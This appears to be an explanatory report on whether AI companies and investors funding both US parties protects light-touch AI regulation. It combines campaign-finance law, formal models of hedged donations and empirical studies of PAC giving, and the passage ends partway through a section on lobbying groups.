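# Does Funding Both Parties Protect Light-Touch AI Policy?

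## What hedged giving and light-touch AI policy mean

Hedged giving means giving money to politicians or committees of both major parties, so the donor has friends in power whoever wins. American companies have done this for decades. In the 2026 elections, AI companies, their executives and their investors also put large sums into both parties. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million* that Leading the Future, a network backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, planned to support friendly Democrats and Republicans and oppose politicians it saw as holding the industry back. A rival network around Public First backs candidates who want stronger safeguards.

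Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, according to MPR News' *Democrats win the U.S. House and take unified control of Congress* (2026), while a Republican president who favors few rules for AI stays in office until January 2029. If having allies in both parties protects the industry, the new majority should change AI regulation very little.

### How money reaches politicians

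Federal law has forbidden companies to give their own money to federal candidates since 1907. *Basics for Beginners* (2026), a guide from the Federal Election Commission (FEC), describes two lawful alternatives. A company can pay to set up and run a political action committee (PAC), which collects money from people connected with the company and gives it to candidates. It can also put its own money into a super PAC, which may raise and spend unlimited amounts to support or oppose candidates but may not give to them or coordinate its spending with them. Wealthy donors also use advocacy nonprofits and party committees.

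The dollar limits below come from the FEC's *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025). The entries on nonprofits follow *Super PACs in Federal Elections*, a report by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's research staff.

| Channel | Who may fund it | Most it may take | What it may do for a candidate | Are donors public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company PAC | Shareholders, executives and administrative staff | $5,000 a year per person | Give up to $5,000 per election | Yes |
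| National party committee | Individuals and PACs | $44,300 a year per individual, $15,000 from an established PAC, and more for special accounts | Give limited sums; spend any amount jointly with the candidate | Yes |
| Super PAC | Individuals, companies, unions | No limit | Advertise independently | Yes, though the original source can stay hidden |
| Advocacy nonprofit, or 501(c)(4) | Individuals, companies, unions | No limit | Advertise independently | Only those who pay for election ads |
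| Party "soft money", until 2002 | Individuals, companies, unions | No limit | Pay for turnout drives and ads that helped the candidate | Yes |

A company PAC gives directly to a candidate's campaign, and the PAC's name must include the company's full name. The amounts it may give are small, and Congress has not tied them to inflation. The money must come from individuals, and the company may ask only its shareholders and its executive and administrative staff for it, according to the Public Affairs Council (2026), an association for corporate political staff. But the company can make the same gift to hundreds of members of Congress.

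Super PACs buy election ads independently of candidates and parties. They appeared in 2010, after the Supreme Court let companies and unions spend freely on election advertising and a lower court struck down limits on donations to groups that do nothing else. The FEC defines an independent ad as one that expressly calls for a candidate's election or defeat and is made without the cooperation or request of the candidate or party. The separation is only partial, because candidates can see who advertises in their races and may ask donors to support a super PAC, provided they ask for no more than the ordinary PAC limit. A super PAC cannot contribute to a senator's campaign, and much of its influence comes from the threat that a donor will fund an opponent, even if the donor never does.

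Federal contractors may not give to super PACs, according to the FEC's *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs*. A technology company that sells to the government therefore has a reason to leave the giving to its executives and investors.

Nonprofits can keep their donors secret from the public. Build American AI, an offshoot of Leading the Future, does not have to disclose its donors and planned to spend eight figures on advertising, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*. Politicians may still know who the donors are. In the litigation over the 2002 campaign-finance law, a former senator confirmed that officeholders knew which friends were behind supposedly independent issue ads.

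Soft money involved large gifts and close contact with donors. Federal limits covered only gifts meant to influence federal elections, so companies, unions and rich individuals could give the national parties any amount for state and local work. The FEC then let the parties spend part of that money on turnout drives and on ads that named federal candidates. Soft money grew from 5% of the two parties' spending in 1984 to 42%, or $498 million, in 2000, according to *McConnell v. Federal Election Comm'n*, the 2003 Supreme Court decision that upheld Congress's ban on the practice. About 800 donors gave roughly 60% of the soft money the parties raised in the 2000 cycle.

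The opinion also shows how gifts to a party left individual officeholders indebted to donors. Officeholders often solicited the money themselves. The parties tallied what each member had raised, and the tally often affected how much help the member's own campaign received. Party committees also sold access in tiers. At the House Democrats' campaign committee, $10,000 a year bought the entry-level program, while $100,000 bought regular conference calls with the House leadership, two private dinners and two retreats.

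Part of that arrangement came back in June 2026, when the Supreme Court struck down the limits on what parties may spend in coordination with their candidates (FEC, *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional*, 2026). Until then, a national party could spend at most $130,600 in coordination with a House candidate. *Supreme Court Decision in National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026), a client note from the law firm Covington, predicts more pressure on major donors and company PACs to give to party committees. The limits on what donors may give those committees still stand. An individual who gives the ordinary maximum to all three national committees of each party spends $265,800 a year. That may well be enough to meet the leaders of both parties, but it is trivial next to Leading the Future's $100 million.

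### Access and elections as motives

An access-seeking donor gives to get a hearing from whoever holds office, while an election-minded donor gives to help a preferred party or candidate win. Writing a second check to the other side cancels the election-minded donor's first check, but it gets the access-seeking donor a hearing from people who may be in charge next year. An access-seeking donor who gives to only one party loses the whole investment if that party loses, so the reason to give to both is stronger when the election result is less certain.

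Fear can also lead donors to give to both parties. Wade Randlett, a technology executive, testified in the *McConnell* litigation that the party a donor had neglected would notice the donor's gifts to its rival and have someone call to ask, "Don't you want to have friends on both sides of the aisle?" Gerald Greenwald, a former airline chief executive, described a worry that competitors might gain an edge with congressional leaders by giving more.

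In the 2000 cycle, 35 of the 50 largest soft-money donors gave to both parties, and 28 of them gave each party more than $100,000. A Supreme Court majority concluded from this that such donors could only have been seeking influence or avoiding retaliation. That goes too far. In the same opinion, the Court quotes an earlier ruling about donors who use parties to help a particular candidate for the sake of one narrow issue. A donor like that can care only about election results and still give to both Democrats and Republicans, because the issue has supporters in both parties.

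Leading the Future's announced plan looks more like this case than like the soft-money giving of 2000, because it picks candidates by their views on AI and opposes those who disagree. Giving to both parties is therefore weak evidence of motive by itself. It helps to know whether the recipients already agreed with the donor and whether they held power at the time.

Hedging across parties also differs from giving to both candidates in one race. A PAC that supports a Democratic committee chair in Oregon and a Republican one in Texas may see both win and keep both relationships. If it instead supports both candidates for the same seat, one gift will go to a loser and the two gifts will offset each other's effect on the result, but the PAC is sure to have supported the winner. A PAC can hedge across parties while strongly preferring one candidate in every race, so a study that counts only donors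 who back both candidates in one race will miss most of this hedging.

### Light-touch policy and preemption

Light-touch AI policy puts few binding duties on AI developers, and its supporters usually pair it with a single national standard that overrides stricter state laws. The legislative framework that the White House published in March 2026 is an example. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws*, the plan would shield developers from lawsuits, avoid creating a new federal rulemaking agency and have Congress preempt state laws on developers' liability. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a foreign-policy think tank, defines preemption as Congress overriding state laws with national standards.

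The industry argues that without preemption, fifty different regimes would slow development and give China an edge (Stan, 2026, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*). Opponents answer that states have written rules while Congress has not, so an override would remove existing protections and put little in their place. Representative Don Beyer, a Democrat, accused the White House of trying to kill state laws without setting even minimal federal guardrails (Law360, *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws*). The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, makes a similar case in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*.

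Federal preemption of state AI laws does not guarantee light regulation. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that in September 2026 Senate negotiators were discussing a bill that would override state AI laws, require developers to design against catastrophic risks, and let the government block the release of unsafe models. Where Congress has not legislated but a state has, federal policy is light, but developers still have duties under state law. Whether regulation is light therefore depends on federal and state law together.

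### Three ways a light-touch policy can last

Durability is how well a policy survives a change in which party holds power. The easiest way to achieve it is for Congress to pass nothing, which requires no majority. Either chamber can stop a bill, the president can veto it, and a minority of 41 senators has long been able to hold up most legislation. A donor who wants no federal legislation therefore needs allies at only one of these points. But federal inaction leaves the states free to pass their own laws. In 2025, more than 40 states introduced about 250 bills on government use of AI alone, according to the National Law Review's *The Politics of AI Regulation* (2026).

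A preemption statute would limit state regulation and would be much harder to remove, because repeal takes another statute. The Senate defeated one attempt to restrict state AI regulation in July 2025. Even if a statute passes, it may expire. A bipartisan House draft that the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) analyzed would override state rules on model development for only three years and leave general state laws and rules on the use of AI products in force.

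An executive order is quicker than either but weaker. It directs federal agencies but cannot by itself repeal a state law, and any later president can revoke it. President Trump signed one in December 2025 that targets state regulation, partly by using federal funding to put pressure on states. The March 2026 framework is weaker still because it changes no law (Morgan Lewis, *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center*, 2026).

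A new majority's power to undo light-touch policy depends on whether its party also holds the White House. The Democratic Congress that takes office in January 2027 cannot end federal inaction, repeal a statute or cancel an order on its own. Each requires a bill, which the president can veto, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Democrats in both chambers introduced a bill in March 2026 to repeal the December order, but the president who issued the order could have vetoed it. The new majority can still hold hearings and refuse to pass a preemption statute.

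A new president could revoke the order alone on the first day in office. If Congress agreed, the president could also end federal inaction or repeal a statute. In the meantime, Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterms, though a federal standard might follow.

### From donations to policy in four links

The claim that funding both parties protects light-touch policy is a chain:

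1. Donors fund both parties.
2. Both parties grant those donors access.
3. Access shapes policy.
4. So policy does not depend on who wins.

The last step, insensitivity to party control, is the claim that regulation is much the same whichever party wins. Any step can fail even if the others hold.

Donors may favor one party heavily, or support only politicians who already agreed with them, in which case the money gains few new allies. They may also fail to get access because super PAC spending creates no direct tie to politicians, or because a party decides that a donor's money will lose more votes than it wins. That risk grows with salience, meaning how much ordinary voters notice and care about an issue.

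Access may also lead to nothing more than a polite meeting. The challengers in *McConnell* argued this and asked for one example of an officeholder who had switched a vote. The Court pointed instead to bills that never passed, relying partly on former Senator Alan Simpson, who testified that tobacco money to Republicans had blocked tobacco legislation and that trial lawyers' money to Democrats had blocked tort reform, the effort to limit lawsuits. In both examples, the money that mattered went to one party. They suggest that donors can block a bill through a single strong ally, but they don't show whether giving to both parties adds protection once that ally loses power.

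Access can move both parties toward lighter AI rules without narrowing the gap between them. Suppose one party wants rules at strictness 8 on a ten-point scale and the other wants 3, and access lowers each by 2. The industry gains under both, but it still faces a 6 or a 1 depending on which party wins. Conversely, if regulation stays the same after a change of majority, that doesn't show that donations worked, because a presidential veto or both parties' concern about China could also explain it.

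## Formal models of donors who fund both parties

A donor who gives $10 million to each party leaves the balance between them about where it was, so the winner has little obvious reason to repay the donor, especially when favors can lose votes. Several formal models offer possible reasons. Giving to both parties works under different conditions in each model, and AI donors may meet the conditions of one but not another.

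### Why a winner might refuse to repay

Early models did not address the problem. In a 1989 model by the Stanford scholar David Baron, candidates sell favors at a set price, and the winner delivers to everyone who paid. Suppose a favor is worth $100,000 to a company, each candidate has an even chance of winning, and each charges $40,000. Each $40,000 gift returns $50,000 on average, so the company should buy from both.

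Morton and Cameron (1992), in *Elections and the Theory of Campaign Contributions*, objected that no sensible candidate would sell on those terms. A candidate's chances depend on how much more or less money she has than her opponent, so a company that gives equally to both does nothing for her. She would do better to sell only to companies that give her opponent nothing, at a slightly lower price. If ten companies each give $40,000 to both candidates, each candidate has $400,000. If she instead offers the favor for $39,000 to exclusive donors and all ten accept, she has $390,000 and her opponent has nothing. The opponent has to answer with a cheaper exclusive offer. Unless something limits how many favors the candidates can hand out, the price falls toward zero and so do the donations.

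An incumbent can go further and refuse to reward donors who also fund the challenger. In the model, this cuts the challenger off from donors seeking favors, and the incumbent wins for certain. Real challengers do raise money, so Morton and Cameron concluded that selling favors cannot by itself explain the pattern of contributions.

Their argument is about two candidates for one seat, so it does not apply to a PAC that backs Democrats and Republicans in different races. It does apply if party leaders care mainly about which party controls the chamber, because gifts to the two parties then cancel out.

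### How repeated elections change the answer

In Morton and Cameron's argument, the candidates set the terms. In Gill and Lipsmeyer's *Soft money and hard choices* (2005), the donor sets them, and parties, which last from one election to the next, replace candidates. The numbers in the last column are illustrative, with sums of money in millions of dollars.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
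| x | One unit of funding; the donor has 2x to spend per election | 10 |
| q | Rise in a party's chance of winning for each x it has over its rival | 0.01 |
| w | What winning is worth to a party | 1,000 |
| a | What it costs the winner to provide one unit of access, including lost votes | 5 |
| y₁, y₂ | What one unit and two units of access are worth to the donor | 40, 60 |
| δ | How much a party values the next election relative to this one | 0.9 |

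A unit of access might be a hearing, help with a regulator or an exemption in a bill. By custom, a party that wins must provide one unit for each x in funding it accepted. Two parties with equal funding are equally likely to win.

If there is only one election, the donor gives nothing because it expects the winner to refuse access. The winner would already have the money, and granting access would lower its payoff by *a*. This holds whether the donor is considering funding one party or both.

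When elections repeat, the donor can give x to each party before every election as long as both have kept their word. If one party refuses access after winning, the donor can stop funding it permanently and give the money to its rival.

Suppose party A has just won and is tempted to refuse. Refusing saves it *a* now. It also saves an average of *a*/2 in each later election, since A would have won about half of them and provided access each time. But the donor now gives 2x to party B, which cuts A's chance of winning by 2q and costs A 2qw per election. A dollar in every later election is worth δ/(1 − δ) dollars today, which is 9 when δ is 0.9. So A keeps its word if:

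a + [δ/(1 − δ)] × a/2 ≤ [δ/(1 − δ)] × 2qw

In the example, refusing access saves A 5 + 9 × 2.5 = $27.5 million and costs it 9 × 20 = $180 million. The donor's money has never given A an edge over B, but A provides the access because refusing would give B an edge.

The threat also has to be believable. If A refuses, the donor will move its money only if B can be trusted with all of it, and B's obligations are now heavier. It owes two units of access instead of one, and it wins more often, with probability ½ + 2q. B keeps its word if:

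2a + [δ/(1 − δ)] × (½ + 2q) × 2a ≤ [δ/(1 − δ)] × 2qw

Multiplying through by (1 − δ) and collecting terms gives Gill and Lipsmeyer's condition:

a ≤ 2δqw / (2 − δ + 4qδ)

With the numbers above, the arrangement holds if a unit of access costs the winner at most $15.8 million. (A similar formula covers a donor who would give the remaining party only x.) This ceiling depends heavily on how long the parties expect the donor to keep giving, because δ also includes the chance that the relationship ends. At a δ of 0.5, the ceiling drops to $6.6 million. A political network that might close down after one or two elections therefore has a weaker hold on the parties than a company that has been giving for decades.

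The donor must also prefer hedging to backing one side. In the example, giving 10 to each party guarantees one unit of access, worth 40, for a net gain of 20. Giving all 20 to one party brings two units of access with probability 0.52, for a net gain of 11.2. Giving 10 to one party and nothing to the other yields 10.4. Hedging is better because the second unit of access is worth only half as much as the first. If both units were worth the same, making y₂ equal to 80, the donor would gain 21.6 by giving all 20 to one party and would stop hedging.

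Hedging is also a poor strategy if the donor's money affects elections too much. A gift to one party makes that party more likely to be in office to repay it, which gives the donor a reason to pick a side. Gill and Lipsmeyer find that when each unit of funding moves the odds by one percentage point, an equal split is best unless additional access is worth almost as much as earlier access. When each unit moves the odds by 12.5 points or more, an equal split is never best. But the money must also matter enough to the parties, because a party gives access only if losing the money would hurt it. Hedging therefore suits donors whose money matters somewhat but does not decide elections.

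Small differences between the parties can lead a donor to give much more to one than to the other. If one party offers about 2% more access per dollar and a second unit of access is worth nearly as much as the first, the donor gives that party 70% of its budget. If extra access loses value quickly, the donor splits its budget almost evenly.

Funding both parties can therefore be a stable arrangement, but it need not come about. The same game has an outcome in which nobody gives anything, and others in which the donor funds only one party because it expects nothing from the other. Gill and Lipsmeyer argue that the donor can steer the parties toward hedging by moving first.

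### Why both parties might want to ban the money

The donor benefits from this arrangement, but both parties would be better off if neither took the money. Each party provides access after about half of all elections, which costs it $2.5 million per election on average in the example, and it gains no advantage over its rival in return.

The two parties cannot easily agree in private to deny donors access. The losing party can't observe whether the winner is secretly granting it. If one party kept the deal, the other could offer access and collect all the donor's future money. A law that bans the donations solves both problems, and Gill and Lipsmeyer suggest that this helps explain why Congress abolished soft money in 2002. They note that the Republicans' lead in soft money had shrunk from 15.8 percentage points in the 1992 cycle to 0.2 in 2000, so neither party lost much of an advantage through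 the ban.

This explanation fits the history only loosely. Of about 1,000 donors who gave at least $100,000 in soft money in the 2000 cycle, 62% gave to only one party. Gill and Lipsmeyer concede that one-sided gifts can also cancel out across donors and give the parties the same reason for a ban. The House bill needed 41 Republicans to break with their party, so it was not really a joint decision by the two parties. Public anger over the collapse of Enron, a large soft-money donor, probably also mattered.

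### Threats that cost the donor nothing

In Gill and Lipsmeyer's model, the donor pays both parties and keeps a threat in reserve. *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (Chamon and Kaplan 2013) shows that the threat alone can sometimes win a candidate's support. Its donor cares about one policy and not about who wins. Before the election, the donor announces how much it will give each candidate, depending on what both do. A candidate who supports the donor's policy loses some informed voters, but advertising wins over other voters.

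An earlier draft, Chamon and Kaplan (2004), in *Political Threats and Patterns of Campaign Contributions*, contains a small example that scales up easily. A donor can spend up to $1 million in a race between candidates A and B. Measure support for its policy in levels, where each level costs a candidate as many votes as $1 million of advertising for her opponent would. Each level is worth $5 million to the donor if the candidate who promised it wins. The donor can use its money in two ways:

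- **Threaten both candidates.** It tells each that if she drops the policy while her opponent supports it, her opponent gets the $1 million. Dropping the policy then costs as many votes as it wins back, so both candidates support it at level 1. The donor pays nothing and gets $5 million of value whoever wins.
- **Pay the favorite.** It gives A $1 million for her support and threatens to give the money to B if A refuses. Refusing would cost A $1 million and hand B $1 million, a swing of $2 million, so A supports the policy at level 2. B offers nothing, because A is getting the money anyway and the donor has nothing left to threaten B with.

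The donor's money moves the odds only slightly, so treat them as fixed. The donor's expected gain is then:

| | A has a 55% chance | A has an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Threaten both candidates | $5 million | $5 million |
| Pay A | 0.55 × $10 million − $1 million = $4.5 million | 0.80 × $10 million − $1 million = $7 million |

In the close race, the donor does better by paying nobody, and both candidates support its policy. In the lopsided race, it does better by paying the likely winner, since a promise from a candidate who will probably lose is worth little. The donor breaks even when the likely winner has a 60% chance of winning. In general, the break-even chance is ½ + 1/(2θ), where θ is the donor's gain from a little more support divided by the harm to voters. In this example, θ is 5.

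In Chamon and Kaplan's model, the donor never pays both candidates in the same race, because giving $2,000 to the stronger and $1,000 to the weaker achieves no more than giving $1,000 to the stronger alone. Morton and Cameron make the same prediction, but in their model the reason is that candidates refuse to reward a donor who pays both sides. Election-minded donors support only the candidate they agree with, and only when the race is close enough for money to matter.

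Chamon and Kaplan tested these predictions on PAC contributions to House candidates from 1984 to 1990. They counted a PAC as non-partisan if each party received at least a quarter of its money. These PACs almost never funded both candidates in a race. Even when the winner got 51% of the vote or less, only 7.4% of their money went to offsetting gifts to opposing candidates. Standard models of influence-buying predict a share near 100%. Non-partisan PACs gave an average of $182,000 to candidates who won easily and $133,000 to candidates in close races, in 2010 dollars, while partisan PACs gave more to candidates in close races.

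The evidence for hidden threats is weaker than the evidence for one-sided giving. In the simple version of the model, non-partisan PACs give nothing in a close race. But a close race attracted more of their money than a lopsided one, about $266,000 against $185,000, because both candidates were raising money from different PACs. Chamon and Kaplan can account for some of this by assuming that donors misjudged which races would be close, or that a small first amount of support is very valuable to them. A donor who only wants access to future officeholders would also favor safe winners.

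However, threats would help explain why industries with a lot at stake give so little. The sugar industry gained more than $1 billion from federal support in 1998 and gave $2.8 million in that election cycle. Eleven sugar PACs each had at least $10,000 in reserve, the most a PAC could give a House candidate. Together they could have given $110,000 to an opponent of any House winner, and that threat adds up to $48 million across all 435 seats. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003), in *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, describe a simpler view, that donations are small because they buy little leverage.

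The $48 million counts the same reserves many times over. The sugar PACs together had about $800,000 in hand, enough to carry out the full threat in about seven races. A threat like this works only while few politicians defy it. A network with $100 million, the sum Leading the Future announced, could threaten every member of Congress with $5 million of hostile advertising, but it could follow through against only 20 of them. If 50 members voted against it together, at least 30 would escape. Politicians may also stop fearing a threat that has never been carried out, so a donor might sometimes spend heavily in one race to be believed in the others.

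The tobacco industry is one case where donors did follow through. Its PACs split their money almost evenly between the parties in 1990. After Democrats backed laws and lawsuits against the industry, the Republican share rose to 79% by the 1998 cycle, and total giving grew almost fourfold. Chamon and Kaplan doubt that the companies simply wanted Republicans to win, because two of the main tobacco PACs kept giving mostly to candidates in safe seats, where money could not change the result.

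### Paying for positions or for victories

A donor who gives to both parties may want to change what the parties stand for, to change which one wins, or both. Grossman and Helpman (1996), in *Electoral Competition and Special Interest Politics*, call the first aim the influence motive and the second the electoral motive, and work out when a donor would act on each.

In their model two parties compete for seats in a legislature. Their positions on some issues, such as abortion, are fixed. On other issues they are flexible, and they choose positions to attract votes and donations. Informed voters judge the parties by their positions. Impressionable voters respond to campaign spending. A party that adopts a donor's position loses informed voters, so the donor must give it enough money to win the same number of votes back through advertising. The smallest gift that will work is:

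minimum gift = votes lost among informed voters ÷ votes each dollar wins among impressionable voters

Suppose a light-touch position on AI would lose a party one percentage point of the vote, and $5 million of advertising wins one point. The donor then has to pay the party $5 million to take the position, whatever the other party does. A donor who wants both parties to take it must therefore pay each of them separately. Neither party gains on the other, but each will accept money from a donor who also funds its rival, because the money makes up for the votes that the position loses. The model assumes that everyone keeps their promises, which Gill and Lipsmeyer set out to explain.

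Parties funded by the same donor can still adopt different policies. In a working paper, Grossman and Helpman (1994) show that each party acts as if it were balancing the donor's interests against those of informed voters. The weight on the donor's interests equals the chance that the party's program becomes law. If the favorite has a 60% chance and the underdog 40%, the favorite gives the donor's interests 1.5 times as much weight as the underdog does. The favorite also receives more money and moves further from what informed voters want.

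The electoral motive matters only if the donor gives a party more than this minimum. Suppose an AI donor expects to be $500 million better off under one party's AI policy than under the other's. If an extra $1 million raises that party's chance of enacting its program by 0.1 percentage points, the expected return is $500,000 and the gift is not worth making. If it raises the chance by 0.3 points, the expected return is $1.5 million and the gift is worthwhile. Grossman and Helpman find that at most one donor per party will normally give for this reason, because a party's victory benefits every donor who prefers it and each would rather let the others pay. A large network that pools the money of several AI investors could be that donor, since pooling reduces the temptation to leave the cost to others.

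### Rival donors, angry voters and the limits of a favor

Gill and Lipsmeyer's model and Chamon and Kaplan's model each have only one donor. A rival donor with its own money, such as the network around Public First, could change the results without spending much. Suppose that in the close race above, a rival promises to match any money the first donor spends against a candidate for opposing the donor's policy. The first donor's threat is then worth nothing, and neither candidate has a reason to support the policy. If the rival can match only $400,000, the threat is worth $600,000 and support falls from level 1 to 0.6. In both cases, nobody has to spend anything.

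A rival could similarly weaken Gill and Lipsmeyer's bargain by promising to replace whatever a party loses when it refuses access. If the party believes the promise, it expects to lose nothing by refusing.

Grossman and Helpman do allow several donors. In their model the members of every organized group carry equal weight with a party, so an unorganized public loses out to an organized industry. If every voter belonged to some organized group, the parties would choose the policies that voters as a whole want. Each donor wants influence with the party that is likely to win, so if all of them expect the less popular party to win, their contributions can cause it to win.

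The models also assume that voters do not punish a politician very much for siding with the donor. That assumption becomes less safe as the salience of AI rises, and the models differ on what happens next:

| Model | Where the voter penalty enters | What happens as it grows |
|---|---|---|
| Gill and Lipsmeyer | It raises the cost of access, *a* | Nothing changes until *a* passes the ceiling, then access and giving both stop |
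| Chamon and Kaplan | It lowers θ | Support shrinks steadily, and the donor pays fewer candidates and relies more on threats |
| Grossman and Helpman | It raises the minimum gift | The donor pays more for the same position or settles for a weaker one |

In the worked examples, the parties' cost of providing access could triple from $5 million and Gill and Lipsmeyer's arrangement would still hold, but a small further rise would end it. In Chamon and Kaplan's example, doubling the penalty halves both candidates' support in a close race. The donor also pays nobody in races where the favorite has less than a 70% chance of winning, up from 60%. A fall in AI donations could therefore mean that the industry is losing influence or that it is relying more on threats, and the positions candidates take would show which.

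All three models assume that a donor's advertising helps the candidate it supports, but voters may also dislike the money itself. If voters learn who paid for an ad and turn against the candidate it praises, the donor's threat to fund an opponent loses its force, and a politician might even welcome the donor's ads for that opponent. Grossman and Helpman (2000), in *Special Interest Groups and Economic Policy*, describe a similar effect with endorsements. Candidates become wary of an endorsement from a group that can gain only at other people's expense, because outsiders treat it as a warning, but they compete for the endorsement when outsiders might gain too. AI companies therefore have good reason to argue that light regulation benefits the whole country, for instance by keeping it ahead of China.

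The favors in some of these models are also much smaller than a preemption law. Gill and Lipsmeyer model private benefits whose costs are spread thinly across the public. Morton and Cameron point out that the models they survey do the same, and compare the favors to helping a voter find a lost Social Security check. A single member of Congress can call an agency on a company's behalf but cannot pass a preemption law alone. Such a law would also benefit AI companies that had given nothing. Grossman and Helpman's model fits preemption better, though it treats each party as a single actor that can commit to a platform, which American parties often cannot do. Companies also have other routes to influence, including charitable giving and political connections, which Bombardini and Trebbi (2025) survey alongside campaign money in *The Political Power of Firms*.

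### Predictions for AI donors

- AI donors who want access will fund both parties but hardly ever both candidates in one race.
- Their money will go mostly to safe winners. If it goes mostly to close races, they are trying to change who wins.
- If a party turns against the industry after taking its money, the donors will move their money to the other party and keep it there. If they go on funding the party that turned, Gill and Lipsmeyer's explanation does not fit them.
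- Politicians whom AI donors could easily target will support light-touch policy more than similar politicians whom they could not, even where the donors have spent nothing.
- That difference will shrink where a rival network has promised to defend politicians who favor stronger rules.
- As AI becomes more salient, Grossman and Helpman's model implies that donors will pay more for the same position, Chamon and Kaplan's that they will pay fewer candidates and get less support, and Gill and Lipsmeyer's that both parties will keep granting access until they suddenly stop.
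- The two parties' AI policies will still differ, and the party that donors expect to win will move closer to the industry.
- Hedged giving will win more help with agencies and exemptions than it wins major laws such as preemption.

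## What contribution records show about which donors hedge

Federal candidates must disclose every PAC contribution and every individual donor who gives more than $200, and researchers have used these records to check whether donors behave as the models predict. Company and trade-association PACs do fund both parties, mostly by giving to incumbents. People who give their own money are more likely to favor one party, so company PACs may be a poor guide to what a network like Leading the Future will do.

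### When a chamber or a seat changes hands

Cox and Magar (1999), in *How Much Is Majority Status in the U.S. Congress Worth?*, used changes of party control, such as the Republican takeover of the House after the 1994 election, to estimate how much access-seeking PACs pay for majority status. Around 1994, it was worth about $36,000 per House member in contributions from corporate and trade PACs, after allowing for committee assignments and voting records. For a bare majority of 218 members, that comes to nearly $8 million. If AI companies' PACs behave the same way, they will give more to Democrats once the party takes over Congress in January 2027, even if Democrats' views on AI have not changed.

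Many other things change in a year when a chamber changes hands, so comparing individual districts gives a cleaner test. *Essays on Campaign Finance and Political Power* (Fouirnaies 2015) includes such a test, which Fouirnaies carried out with Andrew Hall and which first appeared in 2014. Using House elections from 1980 to 2006 and state legislative elections from 1990 to 2010, they compared donations in the next election between districts the Democrat had narrowly won and districts the Democrat had narrowly lost. A party that wins with 50.5% of the vote is probably not much stronger in that district than a party that loses with 49.5%, so a large jump in its later donations should come from holding the seat. Holding the seat raised a party's share of donations by 20 to 25 percentage points, both in Congress and in the states.

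Access-seeking donors reacted much more than other donors. The table shows the share of each group's donations that went to Democrats in the next election, calculated from the study's estimates. The access-seeking group includes companies, trade associations and unions, and the other group consists of individuals and ideological PACs.

| Donors | Democrat had narrowly lost | Democrat had narrowly won | Difference |
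|---|---|---|---|
| Access-seeking groups, U.S. House | 34% | 75% | 41 points |
| Individuals and ideological PACs, U.S. House | 36% | 53% | 17 points |
| Access-seeking groups, state legislatures | 35% | 67% | 32 points |
| Individuals and ideological PACs, state legislatures | 42% | 52% | 10 points |

The House figures understate how strongly companies react because they include unions, which rarely abandon the Democrats. Corporate PACs shifted by roughly 50 to 70 points, compared with about 20 for unions. In the states, energy, technology, healthcare and transportation groups were among the most responsive. All four industries were heavily regulated or undergoing large regulatory changes at the time, and AI companies are now in a similar position.

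Two other explanations fit the evidence less well. Incumbents might raise more because they get free mail and travel, but these mostly help them reach people at home, and out-of-state donors responded about as strongly as home-state donors. Incumbents might also become better fundraisers with practice, but the advantage was no larger for senior members than for new ones. The comparison is limited to districts with close elections, and the House data end four years before super PACs appeared.

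A PAC that gives to incumbents regardless of party will fund both parties because both hold seats. If Democrats hold 55% of the seats and the PAC gives every incumbent the same amount, Democrats get 55% of its money, whatever its managers think of them. An even split between the parties is therefore poor evidence that a PAC likes them equally.

### Who gets the money inside a legislature

Access-seeking donors also care about what an incumbent can do for them. Fouirnaies and Hall (2016), in *How Do Interest Groups Seek Access to Committees?*, matched donations to committee assignments in all 99 state legislative chambers from 1988 to 2014, for more than 300,000 observations. They compared what the same legislator raised before and after changing committees, so that differences in fundraising talent would not distort the result. Industries gave more to legislators who joined the committees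 that oversee those industries. Donors valued a seat on the rules committee, which decides how bills reach the floor, more than a seat on the committees that handle spending and taxes.

Donors also paid for access to the leaders who assign committee seats. To separate this power from leaders' other powers, Fouirnaies and Hall studied reforms that moved it from one leader to another. Gaining it raised a leader's donations by more than joining a relevant committee raised an ordinary member's. Where states adopted term limits, the extra money for these leaders disappeared, but donors kept giving to committee members. That fits Gill and Lipsmeyer's point that a long-running bargain is worth less when the relationship will end soon.

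Donors especially value the power to stop a bill. In a separate study of state legislatures from 1990 to 2010, Fouirnaies found that industries increased their giving to legislators who became chairs of committees overseeing them. The increase was largest where the rules let committees keep bills off the floor. A donor who wants no new AI rules needs this kind of ally, and the chair's party matters little as long as it controls the chamber.

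Powell and Grimmer (2016), in *Money in Exile*, showed how quickly donors drop an ally who loses such a position. When a party loses many House seats, it also loses committee seats, and some of its members have to leave their committees. Because these members are displaced by results in other districts, the change in their donations is a fair measure of what the position was worth. Industries that the committee oversees cut their giving to the displaced members and gave to new members from the other party instead. Partisan donors gave the displaced members more.

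In several of the formal models, donors fund both parties before an election so that the winner will owe them something. In the studies of contribution records, though, much of the business money moves after the result is known. A company that can win over the new chair in January has less reason to pay for her campaign in October, when she may still lose. But if she knows the money will come anyway, she owes the company little. Fouirnaies and Hall's results on term limits suggest that donors take a longer view with legislative leaders than with committee members.

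### Groups that lobby and groups that do not

Another way to find access-seeking donors is to look at which ones employ lobbyists. A 1995 law made organizations report what they spend on lobbying. In *Are PAC Contributions and Lobbying Linked?*, Ansolabehere, Snyder and Tripathi (2000) matched the first full reports, for 1997 and 1998, to PAC records. Of 6,124 groups, 1,209, or about a fifth, both lobbied and gave, and they supplied 86% of all PAC money.

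They then used each group's lobbying spending, divided by its PAC giving, as a rough measure of how much it wanted access. Groups with a ratio of 6 or more counted as eager for access, and groups with a ratio of 0.9 or less did not. More than 60% of corporate PAC money came from the eager groups, and none of the unions' money did. To measure how one-sided a group's giving was, they calculated:

partisan gap = |gifts to Democrats − gifts to Republicans| ÷ total gifts

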